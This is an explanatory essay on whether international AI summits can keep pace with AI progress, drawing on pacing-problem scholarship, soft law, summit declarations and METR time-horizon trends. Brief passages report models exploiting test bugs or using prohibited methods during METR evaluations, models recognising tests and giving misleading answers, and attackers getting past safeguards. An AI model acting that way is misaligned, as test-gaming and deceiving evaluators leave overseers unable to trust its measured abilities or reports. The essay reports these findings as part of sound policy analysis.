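# Can AI summits keep pace with AI? The pacing problem from Bletchley to Seoul to Paris

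## What is the pacing problem, and how does it apply to AI summits?

Since November 2023, governments have held four international summits to discuss the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) with AI companies and researchers. These summits face what legal scholars call the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law and institutions that oversee it.

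The United Kingdom hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at the time, could cause catastrophic harm, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). South Korea and the UK hosted the next summit from Seoul, partly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to link their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) by the think tank CSIS. France held the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with a much wider agenda. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union signed the Paris statement, but the US and the UK refused,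 Business Standard (2025) reported. At India's summit in New Delhi, from 16 to 20 February 2026, the US joined again as one of 88 countries and international organisations that endorsed a broad declaration on AI development, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

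The summit interval, counted from the end of one summit to the start of the next, has grown every time. It was 201 days before Seoul, 264 before Paris and 370 before New Delhi, and it will be 486 before Geneva. That is longer than the 466 days from the end of Bletchley to the start of Paris, a period that included the Seoul summit.

According to CSIS, participants at Bletchley originally wanted a summit every six months to keep pace with AI. The UK government described a slightly looser timetable at the time, with a small virtual summit within six months and an in-person one in France after a year. The French summit took place about three months late, and no later host has returned to the six-month schedule.

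### Why law falls behind

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, set out the pacing problem at length in 2011. He starts by claiming that technology is accelerating. The number of transistors on a chip had been doubling every 18 to 24 months for decades, and the cost of sequencing DNA had fallen 100,000-fold in about ten years. He also counted journals, patents and internet hosts. This is weaker evidence, because a rise in patents doesn't necessarily create anything a legislature has to deal with.

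Legislators tend to write laws as if the technology, and the science behind it, will not change. In 1990 the US Congress added rules for smoggy regions to the Clean Air Act and scaled them to the ozone limit then in force, even though the same Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the rules no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed.

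Marchant then argued that the institutions that could fix such mistakes are slowing down. Legislatures act in brief windows, often after a disaster, and may not return to a subject for decades. Agencies have to produce more and more analysis before a court will uphold a new rule, a trend administrative lawyers call ossification. Courts follow precedent by design, and a single case can take years. When a US appeals court ruled on the Microsoft antitrust case in 2001, the conduct at issue was six years old, and the judges remarked that firms, products and markets would probably have changed by the time any court could assign liability.

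Much of this argument rests on examples and quotations from worried experts, and Marchant acknowledged that scholars dispute how far ossification has gone. Adam Thierer's *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that US authorities had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once. These figures fit the argument but don't prove it, since some rules go unrevised because they still work.

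Wallach and Marchant (2019) conclude in *Toward the agile and comprehensive international governance of AI and robotics* that traditional procedures will produce either no AI regulation or bad AI regulation. If a government rushes a rule through, it will probably be obsolete by the time it takes effect.

Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, distinguished four kinds of legal problem that this lag can cause, using cases from railways to genetic testing. A new activity may need its own law, as when railways endangered their workers and the towns along the line. It may be unclear how existing law applies. Lawyers once had to ask whether a computer printout was admissible in court, and whether data on a computer counted as "writing" for a will. A rule may also cover too much or too little. People at risk of genetic disease, for example, worried that older discrimination laws would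 not protect them. Finally, a rule may rest on a premise that no longer holds. Marchant's example was the Delaney Clause, a 1958 US ban on any food additive found to cause cancer. Congress passed it when scientists thought carcinogens were rare, and did not update it until 1996, long after scientists had learned that most foods contain traces of them.

A summit can directly address only the need for new law. Governments can agree that frontier AI needs special rules, but their declaration can't determine how a judge should apply an existing statute to a chatbot, or repeal an outdated statute.

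### What Marchant proposed

Marchant thought the pacing problem could be addressed by either slowing the technology or speeding up governance. Judging from history, he doubted that slowing would work, especially for technologies with great economic or military value. So he listed nine tools for speeding up governance, ranging from specialised technology courts to sunset clauses, which make a statute expire after a set time so that legislators have to review it. Three of the nine are quite similar to an AI summit.

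One is periodic review. In 1990 California ordered carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles from the 1998 model year, and its regulators reviewed the programme every two years. They repeatedly delayed and rewrote it. This made the programme unstable and encouraged strategic behaviour, but it let the regulators adjust as expectations about the cars changed.

Adaptive management, which Marchant took from ecology, means adjusting policy continually as evidence comes in. Its closest equivalent at the summits is the international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments commissioned the report at Bletchley and arranged for the first version to accompany the Seoul summit (UK government, *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*, 2024).

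Under principles-based regulation, a regulator states in general terms how firms should behave and leaves them to work out the details. British financial regulators have used it most. Summit declarations are similarly general. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) gives developers of powerful AI a strong responsibility for safety, through testing, evaluations "and other appropriate measures", but sets no threshold for any of them.

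The comparison with California is limited because its regulators had a mandate in force, which they could tighten or relax at each review. Governments at a summit have only the previous declaration, which they aren't obliged to revise. The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments launched there, but doesn't amend them.

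### Summits as soft law

Lawyers distinguish hard law, which a court or regulator can enforce, from soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and pledges that nobody can directly enforce. Marchant came to see soft law as the most practical response to the pacing problem, and argued for it in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). He argued that it is irresponsible to wait for legislation that may never come. Fifteen years earlier he had heard some people insist that only hard law could govern nanotechnology, and in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it. Soft law is easier to try out and to abandon if it fails. It also crosses borders, which *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (Wallach and Marchant, 2018) attributes to the fact that it usually belongs to no single agency or jurisdiction.

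Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 AI soft-law programmes from around the world and assessed each against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds of the programmes had no public mechanism to ensure that their commitments were met.

This result is awkward for Marchant, who champions soft law, so he looked at what the more effective programmes had in common. He found that they had a credible way of enforcing the rules indirectly and that the rules were seen as legitimate. Stem cell research has both. Top journals require authors to show that they followed agreed research standards, so scientists who ignore the standards can't publish there. Wallach and Marchant suggested similar levers for AI. Insurers could refuse to cover a company that ignores a code of conduct, and courts could treat the code as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The US Federal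 Trade Commission can already act against a company for deceiving consumers if it breaks its own public promises.

The AI summits produce soft law. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes the Paris statement as a "non-binding instrument", and a draft of the New Delhi declaration circulated by the Council of the European Union (2026) refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". The summits are therefore already an example of the remedy that Marchant recommended. If a summit text is out of date when governments sign it, that is a problem with the remedy, whose main advantage was supposed to be speed, whereas a parliament that takes five years over an AI statute illustrates the pacing problem itself.

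Summits are also poorly placed to use the indirect levers, because most of those levers work on companies and most summit texts come from governments. A regulator might in principle hold AI companies to the safety commitments they made at Seoul, but a declaration signed by ministers gives an insurer or a consumer agency very little to hold a company to.

Summits also differ from the standing international committee that Wallach and Marchant wanted to coordinate soft law on AI. The committee would collect existing programmes in one place, look for gaps, warn of new problems early and score programmes on whether they met their own goals. It would also convene the interested parties, which is the part of the job that summits do well. But a standing committee can issue a warning at any time, while leaders at a summit have to wait for the next one.

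### Is the gap really a problem?

Some writers welcome the gap. Larry Downes wrote in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) says Downes saw this as closer to a "pacing benefit". People who hold this view worry that early rules can lock in bad choices. The Collingridge dilemma is the related difficulty that by the time people know what a technology will do, it has become hard to steer. Marchant partly agreed with the case for waiting. In 2011 he thought it was too early to regulate nanotechnology, because nobody could yet say where the field was going or even define it properly. He also pointed to US courts that had to decide whether silicone breast implants were safe before scientists had produced adequate data.

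*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes much further. It argues that breakthroughs since the printing press have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the legislation protects established firms and discourages experiment. On this view, the general rules of the common law, which judges build up case by case, can already handle new technology. Bennett Moses argues more modestly in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that most new technologies don't require the law to change. For example, killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device.

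The lock-in objection is much weaker for summits, because governments can ignore a non-binding declaration that turns out to be wrong. This is one of the better arguments for soft law. The case for the common law is also weaker here, since it concerns what courts can do within one legal system, whereas the countries at Bletchley met because they thought many AI risks were international.

Stability is another reason for law to move slowly. Warren Burger, later Chief Justice of the United States, wrote in 1967 that it was not the law's function to keep fully in pace with science. People plan their lives and businesses around rules, which is hard to do if the rules change every year. This is a fair defence of slow statutes but a weaker one of slow summits, since nobody can rely on a summit declaration in court.

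Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, raises a deeper objection by rejecting the idea that law trails behind technology. Her *Law, Science, and Technology* argues that law shapes what a society accepts as proof, what counts as an invention, who owns it and how much risk is acceptable, and so helps set the conditions under which people make discoveries. *Making Order* (Jasanoff, 2007) adds that law and science are so entangled that a patent trial or an evidentiary hearing can reveal as much about how people produce scientific knowledge as a study of a laboratory. Scholars call this view co-production. The abstract of the University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26* applies it to the idea of lagging law, which it says "profoundly misrepresents" how law, science and technology relate.

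The summit series gives this view some support. The UK and the US announced their AI safety institutes around the time of Bletchley, and Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced theirs by the end of Seoul. Part of what governments know about the dangers of AI models now comes from bodies that developed alongside the summits, so the summits have helped shape the science. Still, co-production doesn't solve the pacing problem, because governments can influence a technology and still act too late. Antitrust law surely shaped the software industry, even though the Microsoft ruling came six years after the conduct.

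Bennett Moses also doubted the metaphor of a race, because it treats law and technology as if their progress could be measured on the same track. People who complain that law fails to "keep up" rarely define what keeping up would mean. For a summit text, keeping up can be defined fairly concretely as dealing with the AI systems that exist when governments sign it, and being acted on before newer systems replace them.

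### Three places to lose time

Under that definition, a summit can lose time while governments find out what AI systems can do, agree on a response, or carry it out.

The delay in knowing is the time between a system gaining an ability and governments understanding it. The Bletchley Declaration reflects this delay, describing the capabilities behind the main risks as "not fully understood" and "hard to predict". Five months later Lee Jong-Ho, the South Korean minister preparing the Seoul summit, said that AI was advancing at a pace "that exceeds our expectations". Holding summits more often would do little to shorten this delay, because governments need testing, access to models and people who can interpret the results.

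The delay in agreeing runs from that understanding to a signed text. The EU's preparations for Paris show how that time can be spent. On 19 November 2024 the European Commission announced that it intended to endorse the summit's statements, and on 2 December it received authority to negotiate, according to the Council of the European Union. National delegations discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, and the final version reached the Council on 4 February, six days before the summit opened. By the first discussion, 237 of the 264 days between the Seoul and Paris summits had passed. This is one signatory's timetable, and the French hosts may well have started drafting sooner. But it suggests that governments can settle a non-binding text in a few weeks when a deadline forces them to, and that much of the delay in agreeing is the wait for the next summit. Timing was also tight in New Delhi,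 where Fortune reports that the declaration, which many expected on the Friday, came out late on the Saturday. The official summit had closed on the Friday, going by News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

The delay in carrying out commitments begins after the summit and varies a great deal. The UK announced its AI safety institute a week before Bletchley. The UK government reported that by April 2024 the institute had published its approach to testing models and signed an agreement with the United States. That was quick, and it depended mainly on one government spending its own money. When many governments or companies have to act, a summit has no staff to follow up and no penalty for those who do nothing. This leaves it exposed to the weakness that Marchant and Gutierrez found in two-thirds of the programmes they studied.

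## How much did AI change between one summit and the next?

How much these delays matter depends on what developers release while governments wait. Four releases came shortly before the Seoul summit or between Seoul and Paris. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made three of them, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the other.

| Release | Date | Next summit | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Seoul | 8 |
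| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | Paris | 151 |
| o3 (announcement only) | 20 December 2024 | Paris | 52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | Paris | 21 |

### From GPT-4o to DeepSeek-R1

GPT-4o was released closest to a summit, but it hardly changed what the best models could do. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), it matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code, and was better at other languages, images and sound. ChatGPT's voice mode had previously used separate models to transcribe speech, write a reply and read it aloud, which took 5.4 seconds on average with GPT-4. GPT-4o processed sound directly and could answer in about a third of a second. It also ran twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, cost developers half as much, and was free for ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI debuts new model with enhanced real-time voice abilities* (2024) quotes OpenAI's Mira Murati saying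 that it brought "GPT-4 level intelligence to everyone", with a more major update due later that year. A delegate in Seoul who knew GPT-4 well therefore still knew roughly what the best models could do, though many more people could now use a model that good.

Four months later, OpenAI introduced a new method with o1-preview, a reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model tries different approaches and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more computation when answering. A finished model could therefore do better if someone paid for the extra computation.

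The gains in mathematics were large. On the 2024 AIME, a hard exam for American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. But OpenAI had not yet released o1 in September, and the o1-preview that people could use then solved 45%. It couldn't browse the web or read uploaded files, and subscribers could send it only 30 messages a week at launch. OpenAI (2024) expected GPT-4o to remain more capable for many common cases for a while.

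Later measurements by the research group Epoch AI show the same unevenness. On a mock version of the AIME, Epoch AI's *o1-preview* lists the model at 31% and GPT-4o at 6%. On Epoch's general capability index, the two models score much closer together, at 134 and 128, while the best model now scores 173. So o1-preview was a large improvement in mathematics and programming and a modest one elsewhere. The method mattered more than this first model because it gave developers a new way to improve their systems. The US and UK governments had some warning, because OpenAI had given their AI safety institutes early access to a research version.

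OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored much higher, but at first only as a preview, as Goldman (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people, GPT-4o had scored 5%. The o3 preview scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called this a "step-function increase in AI capabilities". However, OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the test's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize, which runs the test, estimated that the higher score cost $4,560 per puzzle, whereas a person would do one for about $5.

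The other striking result was on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen said every existing system scored below 2% and o3 could exceed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI released the full o3 on 16 April 2025, 64 days after the Paris summit ended. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch published its own results two days later, in which the released model scored about 10%.

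OpenAI's 25% could still be a real result. Epoch suggested that OpenAI may have used more computation or better supporting software, or tested on a different subset of the problems, and OpenAI's December chart had also shown a lower score close to Epoch's. Epoch had ties to OpenAI, which had commissioned 300 of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, but it had little reason to understate its funder's score. ARC Prize's tests showed a similar drop. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released o3 did significantly worse than the version ARC Prize had tested in December, and OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the two versions were different.

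Even 10% was about five times the previous best, so o3 was still a jump. But anyone in Paris who relied on the December figures would have overestimated the model OpenAI later sold. Outsiders had little time to check. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply by 10 January 2025, a month before the summit, to test the company's next models.

DeepSeek-R1 is the hardest of these releases to classify. In ability, it roughly caught up with o1. The company's technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports 79.8% on the 2024 AIME for R1 and 79.2% for the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December. But OpenAI kept o1's parameters private and hid its raw reasoning from users, whereas DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, so anyone could download and run the model. DeepSeek also explained its training method, which automatically rewarded the model for correct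 answers to problems a computer can check.

The method for building reasoning models went from one company's secret to public knowledge in 130 days, less time than has passed between any two consecutive summits so far. This wider access may matter more to governments than a higher score would have, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas OpenAI can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

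Independent evaluations often arrived after the summits. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists the publication date of each of its reports in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Its GPT-4o report came out 77 days after the Seoul summit ended, and its DeepSeek-R1 report came out 22 days after Paris. METR published its o1-preview report on the day the model came out, with OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI also cooperated on the GPT-4o report, so cooperation doesn't guarantee a quick report.

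### Measuring growth with time horizons

Developers choose which test scores to advertise, which makes it hard to measure overall progress across these releases. METR's time horizon puts models on a common scale. It is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes.

To measure it, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times. Models mostly do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from how long a task takes people, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

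A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

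*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. We can use this to estimate how much AI changes between summits. If the horizon doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) over t days. With a doubling time of seven months, or about 212 days, the 201 days between Bletchley and Seoul come to 0.95 doublings, so the horizon would have grown by a factor of about 1.9.

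In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its estimates using an expanded test, which had 228 tasks instead of 170 and about twice as many that take a person eight hours or more. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

| Summit interval | Days | Growth if doubling takes 212 days | 131 days | 89 days |
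|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley to Seoul | 201 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Seoul to Paris | 264 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| Paris to New Delhi | 370 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 18 |
| New Delhi to Geneva | 486 | 4.9 | 13 | 44 |

The 131-day estimate is probably the best guide, because it covers the whole period since Bletchley and uses more models than the 89-day one. The figures for Geneva are projections that assume the trend continues until June 2027.

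The intervals between summits grew while the horizon's doubling time shrank, and the two effects compound. On the seven-month trend, the horizon would have grown by a factor of 1.9 between Bletchley and Seoul. To hold growth between summits to that factor with a doubling time of 131 days, governments would have to meet about every 124 days, but the current interval is almost four times that long.

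The horizons of actual models grew at least as fast as the table suggests. METR puts the original GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. It added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, the last day of the New Delhi summit. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, roughly 200 times GPT-4's horizon. Its author had expected the best model to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 was halfway there by February.

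### How far to trust the time horizon

A 200-fold increase in the time horizon doesn't make a model 200 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are near the bottom of that range, at 3.5 and about 6 minutes. Some of the growth after Seoul was therefore easier than the factors in the table imply, and later growth was harder.

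The times for people are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January revision and relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The summit calculation depends only on the doubling time, so such an error should have little effect on it. However, the analysis couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong. The choice of tasks also matters. METR's revision alone cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

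A more basic limitation is that the tasks are mostly about software, with clear goals and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier work, and a longer horizon on programming tasks is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The calculation gives governments a rough idea of how quickly one important ability is growing, but they would need to know more to set rules for all the risks on a summit's agenda.

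### The wait for Geneva

In 2026 models began to exceed what METR's test could reliably measure. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often exploited bugs in the tests or used methods that the tasks prohibited. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

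METR updated its tests in November to include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also says that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

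Scores on other tests rose even faster. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the puzzles that o3 did well on, puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The standard score is the fairer comparison with March, and it still shows a rise of about 70 percentage points in eight months. Models had needed four years to get from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1.

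In April 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general release and restricted it to selected organisations, which could use its hacking ability to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with added safeguards. Both decisions came more than a year before the Geneva summit.

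Mythos Preview missed the New Delhi summit by less than ten weeks, so governments face a wait of more than 400 days between its release and the next summit. As of 5 December 2026, that summit is still 198 days away, almost as long as the whole interval between Bletchley and Seoul.

A release can also come just before a summit, when governments are already drafting the text. DeepSeek released R1 six days after EU delegations first discussed drafts for Paris. Governments could still have added something about R1, but they would have had to agree quickly about a model that METR had not yet reported on. A release that misses the text has to wait for the following summit, which for R1 was New Delhi, 392 days after its release. More frequent summits would shorten both waits, but governments would still have only three weeks to understand a model like R1 before signing.

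## Did the summit texts fall behind the technology?

The Paris statement doesn't mention reasoning models, perhaps because governments ran out of time; they endorsed it three weeks after DeepSeek released R1. It also doesn't mention frontier AI, which governments had been writing about since 2023. The word "frontier" appears eight times in the Bletchley Declaration, twice in the Seoul Declaration (both in one sentence) and never in the Paris statement. The pace of AI development alone doesn't easily explain why governments wrote less about the most advanced systems while those systems were improving quickly.

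### What governments wrote about frontier AI

At Bletchley, governments defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", together with some narrower systems that could cause harm. The text leaves it unclear whether "today" means November 2023. If it does, the definition now covers any model as good as GPT-4, including some that anyone can download. If "today" means whenever the text is read, the definition always covers the best systems, but a company would struggle to tell whether a particular model counts. The definition is vague on either reading, but o1, o3 and R1 didn't make it obsolete.

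The same governments warned of deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Later releases have given these warnings more support. *Second Key Update* (2025), by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview in 2026 similarly supports the warning about cybersecurity.

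The declaration has nothing on open weights, an omission that R1 made more serious. Governments encouraged developers to explain how they would "measure, monitor and mitigate" harmful capabilities, but a developer can't monitor a model that runs on other people's computers. Meta had released open-weight models before Bletchley, so governments could have dealt with the subject at the time.

Otherwise the text has lasted well. New Zealand joined the declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit and six weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, and the wording did not need updating first.

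At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU wrote only one sentence about frontier AI. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), they recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy it, and noted companies' safety commitments. They didn't define frontier AI or name any specific danger from it, so neither GPT-4o nor any later model could make that sentence false. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the copy from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, they called it "imperative" to guard against all AI risks, including those from frontier models.

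The Paris statement, 799 words long by the columnist Parmy Olson's count, is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy and international cooperation. In the final text from the Prime Minister of Canada, governments use the phrase "risks of AI" only for risks to information integrity. They also favour solutions "focusing on open AI models", a description that R1 fits quite well. But Bengio and colleagues point out that people can modify such models without the developer's oversight, and the governments did not mention this problem.

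### Principles that can't go out of date

Later model releases didn't make any of these texts false, because governments made few claims that a new model could contradict. But such general sentences may also require nothing.

Under the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, developers of powerful AI have a strong responsibility for safety. That doesn't settle whether DeepSeek, a Chinese company, failed in that responsibility when it published R1's weights, because the principle can reasonably be read either way. A critic could argue that DeepSeek gave up its ability to withdraw a dangerous model. A defender could reply that the company explained its training method, and that the declaration calls only for "context-appropriate" transparency.

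Some equally general wording did lead to action. Governments at Bletchley resolved to support research on frontier AI safety and to sustain their shared understanding of the risks "as capabilities continue to increase". This led to Bengio's scientific report, for which the UK provided a secretariat. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 30 nations had agreed to the project. Because the project had a person in charge and summits as deadlines, anyone could see whether it was late.

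Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still used the declaration as a mandate 27 months after Bletchley, quoting its sentence about risks at the frontier to explain the focus of the report's second edition. A general principle can therefore be useful for years, but mostly when governments give someone a job under it.

### A report that was out of date on publication

The report is also the clearest measurable example of lag. Its 96 experts finished writing the full version, which followed an interim one for Seoul, on 5 December 2024. The UK government published it on 29 January 2025, 12 days before the Paris summit. In the 55 days between completion and publication, OpenAI announced o3 and DeepSeek released R1.

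Bengio therefore added a note at the front of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). He wrote that OpenAI's early results for o3 were significantly stronger than those of any previous model on several of the hardest tests. The results included a breakthrough on the ARC-AGI puzzles that many experts, including him, had recently thought out of reach. He asked people to read the report's risk assessments knowing that AI had since improved. He also mentioned R1 as evidence that developers were making this kind of reasoning cheaper.

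Bengio wrote the note so quickly that he had to rely on what OpenAI had announced. His chart included o3's December score on FrontierMath, but the version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored well below that. Bengio did warn that there was no public information about how o3 performed in the real world. But a note written this soon couldn't have been fully reliable, because OpenAI hadn't yet released the model.

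Writing on the report stopped 67 days before the Paris summit opened. If METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, it would have grown by a factor of about 1.4 in that time. The report was therefore still a reasonable guide to most of what AI could do, but it lacked the evidence that developers could push the method behind o1 much further, and so soon.

The longer wait came after the full report. Bengio's team published its first "Key Update", a short supplement, on 15 October 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report (2025). That was 259 days later, almost as long as the interval between Seoul and Paris. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in *First Key Update* (2025) that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", with significant changes possible within months or even weeks.

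Bengio and colleagues reported that, in less than a year, the best models had gone from solving about 40% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software tasks, to more than 60%. The best time horizon had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours. In laboratory studies, some models had recognised that researchers were testing them and had given misleading answers. But Bengio and colleagues also found that models did much worse on realistic workplace tasks than on standard tests, and that AI had so far had little effect on overall employment.

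The second Key Update, in November, covered safeguards. Developers had made their models somewhat harder to trick, but attackers with ten tries could still get past the defences about half the time. Bengio and colleagues published their second full report in February 2026, ahead of the New Delhi summit. This time the report covered only risks that arise at the frontier of AI and left out subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright.

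Scientists produced three publications between Paris and New Delhi, while governments produced no new summit text. The scientists had an advantage because they didn't need governments to agree on every line. Experts nominated by governments gave technical feedback, but the writers had the final say. Key Updates can therefore shorten the delay in learning what AI can do, but not the delay in agreeing on a response.

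Even a report written very quickly will be slightly out of date. In 2026 a United Nations panel of 40 scientists and other experts, co-chaired by Bengio and Maria Ressa, wrote its first assessment in about six weeks, with figures that ran through May. When the panel presented the report on 1 July, Ressa said at a United Nations briefing that May "already feels like a while ago".

### Who says that summits lag

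Several prominent people have said that governance can't keep up with AI, but few of them were talking about summits. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), an opinion piece in the newsletter Transformer, argued for quicker scientific reports, based mainly on test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, the best score had risen from about 5% to about 25% in 2025. This is good evidence that an annual report goes out of date, but weaker evidence about summit declarations, which contain no test scores.

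After the Paris summit, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity" in a statement on the company's website and wrote that governments must "accelerate our actions to match accelerating AI progress". His main evidence was his forecast that by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, AI systems would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei's company sells AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to describe them as powerful, but he was also asking governments to enforce transparency on companies like his own.

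Much of Amodei's complaint was about the agenda. He wanted the next summit to concentrate on security risks, economic disruption and keeping democracies ahead in AI, all of which a summit could address without meeting any sooner.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) makes the broadest claim, that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people can "measure or govern them". The panel supports the measurement claim well. Developers control most of the information about their own models. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, get almost perfect scores on a growing number of those tests, and may recognise when they are being tested. But all six problems that the panel lists in this part of the report concern testing, and it offers less evidence there that governments would still be too slow if they had good measurements.

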